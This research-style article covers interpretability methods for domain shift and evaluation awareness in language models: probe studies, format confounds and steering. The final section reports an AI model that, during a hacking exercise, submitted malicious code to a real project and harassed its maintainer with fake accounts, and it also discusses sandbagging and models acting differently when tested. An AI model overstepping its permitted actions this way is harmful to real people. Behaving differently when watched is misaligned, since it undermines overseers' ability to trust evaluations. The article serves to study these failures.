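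Another safeguard is to check whether the changed vector is close to natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common intervention methods moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift does not undermine a conclusion about the output if the later layers are insensitive to it. But in a network the researchers constructed, adding the average difference between two classes reversed a decision by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input. Moving the changed vector back into the range of natural ones removed the effect.

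Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the method to produce vectors close to natural examples. On artificial data, this cut the distance between the natural and changed distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that unusual pathways may still be active even when the distance is smaller. A change can also appear harmless in one context and alter the answer in another, so it needs testing on varied inputs.

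### Changing the input

Changing the image doesn't require choosing a direction in activation space, and every layer processes the changed image normally. Examples from the robot study are changing the brightness and pasting in simulated patches. If brightening one dark image corrects the robot's estimated position, brightness affected that decision.

The edited image can still be unrealistic, since brightening it may also amplify camera noise. Even without that problem, the edit doesn't show which layer or units caused the error.

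An edit can also miss a cause when either of two cues is enough to produce the decision. Suppose a network labels an image "night" if the sky is dark or the headlights are on. If an image has both cues, changing only one leaves the label the same, so the engineer also has to change them together. Conversely, a strong change to one feature can overwhelm the others, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, and make that feature look like the only cause.

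Combining the methods therefore helps. If brightening the image corrects the answer, the engineer can record the new activations and copy only their domain component into the original vector. If that also corrects the answer without producing unusual activations, it is good evidence that brightness affected this decision through that component.

### Using the map to choose test cases

These tests take time, and a map is a convenient way to decide where to start. Cirillo and colleagues similarly treat visualisation as a source of hypotheses for interventions to test. Colouring the points by the network's answer or score, as well as by domain, makes three kinds of input easier to find:

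- real inputs in a separate cluster with many errors
- neighbouring inputs with different answers, which may lie on either side of a decision boundary
- simulated and real partners that are far apart but have the same answer, which may differ only in ways the network ignores

The engineer should also test errors from elsewhere on the map. Suppose removing the domain component corrects 14 of 20 errors in a separate cluster but only 3 of 20 errors chosen at random from the other real inputs. The cluster has then helped identify a group of failures with a common cause. If removing the component instead corrects 13 of the 20 random errors, it matters about as much outside the cluster, which the engineer would have missed by testing only the cluster.

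## Language models on staged tests and in real use

Developers test a language model on invented scenarios before the public uses it. These staged prompts correspond to a robot's simulated inputs, and users' requests correspond to the real ones. A test predicts behaviour in use only if the model handles both kinds of input alike in the ways that affect that behaviour. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in tests partly because the prompts contain details typical of tests, it could refuse a much smaller share of real requests, which lack those details. A model could also deliberately give wrong answers in a test of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging.

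Evaluation awareness is the usual term for a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites reports of it in system cards from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are the documents developers publish about new models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

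Staged tasks can also differ from real ones in substance. Lee (2026) argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that programming and mathematics have a small sim-to-real gap because exact rules decide whether an answer is right. Most office work involves other people, who are much harder to simulate. Lee's argument is about training, but a test that imitates office work has the same difficulty.

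### Comparing activations layer by layer

Most of these studies record the residual stream, a running total for each token to which every layer adds its output. The engineer takes the last token's vector, or the average over all tokens, as the activation vector for the prompt. The simplest comparison at layer $\ell$ is the difference of means:

$$v_\ell = \bar a_\ell^{\text{test}} - \bar a_\ell^{\text{use}}, \qquad s_\ell(x) = v_\ell\cdot a_\ell(x).$$

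A high score $s_\ell(x)$ means that prompt $x$ resembles the test prompts along this direction. Logistic regression instead learns the weights that best separate labelled examples. Both methods give a linear probe, which acts as a domain classifier that distinguishes test prompts from prompts in real use.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (the AUC of the Euclid search), which here is the probability that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random real one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score real prompts higher than test prompts.

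A PCA plot of each layer's activations can show where a large difference between tests and real use appears, but a probe can detect much smaller differences.

### Probe studies

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each of six training sets, they computed a difference-of-means probe at each of the model's 80 layers. They then kept the probe with the highest AUROC on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models can tell about their own circumstances. The six chosen probes had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.83. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layers.

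The probe that generalised best to other datasets came from layer 23 and had an AUROC of 0.82. Guessing from the length of the prompt gave 0.58, counting special characters gave 0.60, and a random direction gave 0.52.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied this probe to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified all the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts and 81% of the role-playing ones. It classified only 37% of the prompts in the fourth set as tests. Those prompts are short and closer to real situations. The team concluded that many safety tests may already look artificial to models.

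Heidari and colleagues extended the comparison to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested their probes on 100 real conversations from the WildChat collection and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty test, and repeated this with ten different samples. In every model, the probe for at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7.

However, the best layer was picked from several dozen, so its high score is partly luck, and some layers, especially in the Olmo models, scored below chance. The result also depended on which tokens the probe used. In Nemotron, a probe on the last token's vector had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but was near chance in later layers. Averaging the vectors over tokens also separated the prompts in the middle layers.

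Olmo's developers publish versions from several stages of training, so the team could check when the separation appeared. It was already present in the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and it grew after training on example responses. Later training hardly changed the direction. A base model has to distinguish school maths problems from casual chat to predict the next word, so its separation may reflect different kinds of writing rather than anything to do with being tested.

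### The format objection

Benchmark questions often have lettered options and a fixed layout, while users write freely. A probe could reach a high AUROC by detecting the layout. Nguyen and colleagues' probe may have done this, since it tended to misclassify real requests that looked like benchmark maths problems.

Suppose one unit's activation is 4 for a benchmark layout and 0 for free-form text, and another's is 1 for a test and 0 for real use. An engineer computes a standard probe from tests in the benchmark layout and real requests in free-form text. The difference of means is (4, 1), and the threshold halfway between the two groups' scores is 8.5.

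| Prompt | Activations | Standard probe's score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | (4, 1) | 17 | Test |
| Real request, free text | (0, 0) | 0 | Real use |
| Real request, benchmark layout | (4, 0) | 16 | Test |
| Test, free text | (0, 1) | 1 | Real use |

The probe correctly labels the two kinds of prompt used to compute it and mislabels the other two. A PCA map of all four would be just as misleading, because layout accounts for 94% of the variance. But the activations do contain the right information. If the engineer computes the probe from all four kinds, the difference of means is (0, 1) and the probe labels every prompt correctly.

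Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the standard probe on 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 real requests of similar length. For the third group, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote real requests as benchmark questions. The fourth group consisted of opening lines from MuTual, a test based on conversations. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

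| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The results were similar at other layers. Rewriting the real requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the standard probe was responding to layout and not to formal language. DeepSeek at first filled in some of the answers in the multiple-choice rewrites, which could have hidden the effect of layout. The standard probe classified only 55–70% of these rewrites as tests, but about 94% after Devbunova removed the answers.

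This result also casts doubt on claims about larger models. Devbunova cites work by Chaudhary and colleagues in which probes separated tests from real use better as models grew from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Without a control for format, the improvement could simply reflect larger models representing layout more clearly.

### Replies to the objection

Devbunova interprets the second probe's success as a sign that it learned the context, and doesn't claim that models lack information about whether a prompt is a test. That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the opening line of a conversation gives little indication that it comes from a test. Perfect accuracy on such lines therefore suggests that the probe recognised the style of MuTual, and it may also have recognised DeepSeek's writing in the rewritten requests. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from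 the same four groups, which contain the same clues. A harder test would use prompts from new sources, rewritten by a different model.

Another reply is to compute the direction from pairs that differ only in the stated context, so that it can't come from a difference in layout between the two halves of a pair. Heidari and colleagues used 16 such pairs, including "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Nguyen and colleagues built their best probe from pairs that contained the same question, whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, and differed only in the answer, yes or no.

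But both teams then tested their probes on ordinary benchmarks and real conversations, which differ in layout. If a model associates the word "evaluator" with benchmark-like text, the direction will separate those prompts by layout. The pairs also state the context outright, whereas a model in a realistic test would have to infer it from clues. A more convincing study would also hold the request and layout fixed in the final test and vary only the evidence that the situation is staged.

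A study can also control for too much. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three types of reasoning, using one benchmark for each type. Accuracy was 100%, but it fell to chance after the team removed the variation associated with the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They concluded that the probes had detected format. However, because each type had only one benchmark, removing the variation associated with the benchmark's identity also removes any average difference between the types, whatever its cause. A study with one source of tests and one source of real requests would have the same problem if it controlled for source.

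Probes have also given different results on safety tests. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and neither of Devbunova's probes classified any of their prompts as tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probe, however, flagged most of the deception scenarios. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a claim that a model can recognise safety tests should specify the tests and the probe.

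### Do the probes' directions affect behaviour?

Even a probe that detects context correctly may rely on information that the model doesn't use. To check, Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at various strengths recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt indicating that the model was in real use recovered 83%, bringing accuracy back to about 51%.

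This is good evidence that the direction did not control the sandbagging in this experiment, where the model was instructed to underperform. Sandbagging might depend more on the direction when a model does it because it has detected a test. Devbunova describes an experiment closer to this case, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests and found a direction whose removal suppressed the behaviour. Because the model was trained for this purpose, the result shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is in ordinary models.

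Heidari and colleagues compared their probes' scores with what the models wrote. They collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and another model graded each response from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test). At least 94% of each model's responses received a 0. The correlation between probe score and grade never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with random directions. With so few grades above 0, though, even a useful probe might show only a weak correlation.

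Steering the activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models tested, so the direction has some effect on the output. But the direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may make the model mention evaluators more often without changing how honestly it answers.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK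 AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model's reasoning text described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that description had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction.

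The team went back to the moment just before the model submitted the code and replaced the transcript with a summary of the work so far, as software for long tasks often does. They made up to 16 edits to the summary that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model then continued the task while a simulator produced responses to its actions. In separate runs, the team asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

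With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. Yet with 16 edits it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where preparing an attack counted as continuing. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. The summary could therefore change the model's behaviour, but an explicit prohibition had an effect that information about the target did not.

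Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### What the replay shows about activations

Järviniemi and colleagues analysed actions, answers and reasoning text, not activations, and the unchanged behaviour is consistent with several explanations. The edits may have changed the activations without affecting the choice of action, just as the mug network's readout might not depend on unit 3. The edits may instead have had little effect on the activations during the task, and the question itself may have made the information about the maintainer relevant. Or the activations may still have indicated a staged exercise because of the rest of the summary.

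The replay compared different descriptions of the target, but every run took place in a simulator, so it did not compare a test with real use. The real incident is the closest thing to a real input, and the model attacked there too. But the replay started at a point where the model was about to attack, so it can't show how often the model would reach that point in ordinary use.

An activation study could narrow down the explanations. Researchers with access to the model could record its activations with the 16 edits and with 16 irrelevant edits of the same length, to control for the extra text. If a direction in the activations separated the two sets on new scenarios, they could strengthen it during the task and count the attacks. If attacks fell, but did not fall similarly when they strengthened random directions, this would suggest that the information was present but normally too weak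 to affect the action.

A model's statements about whether its situation is real are a poor substitute for comparing its activations on simulated and real inputs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its responses treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such files. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly described its environment as a simulation in its reasoning text, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Models also sometimes describe real work as a simulation outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which gives a rate of 0.76% for such statements in internal use.

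Activations would be especially useful for interpreting improvements between models. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But a possible alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning text in 2% of runs, and much more often in that of the newer Anthropic models. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising the test. Weakening a well-validated test direction in a newer model would help separate these explanations. If attacks then became common, the model's good results would probably depend on recognising the test.
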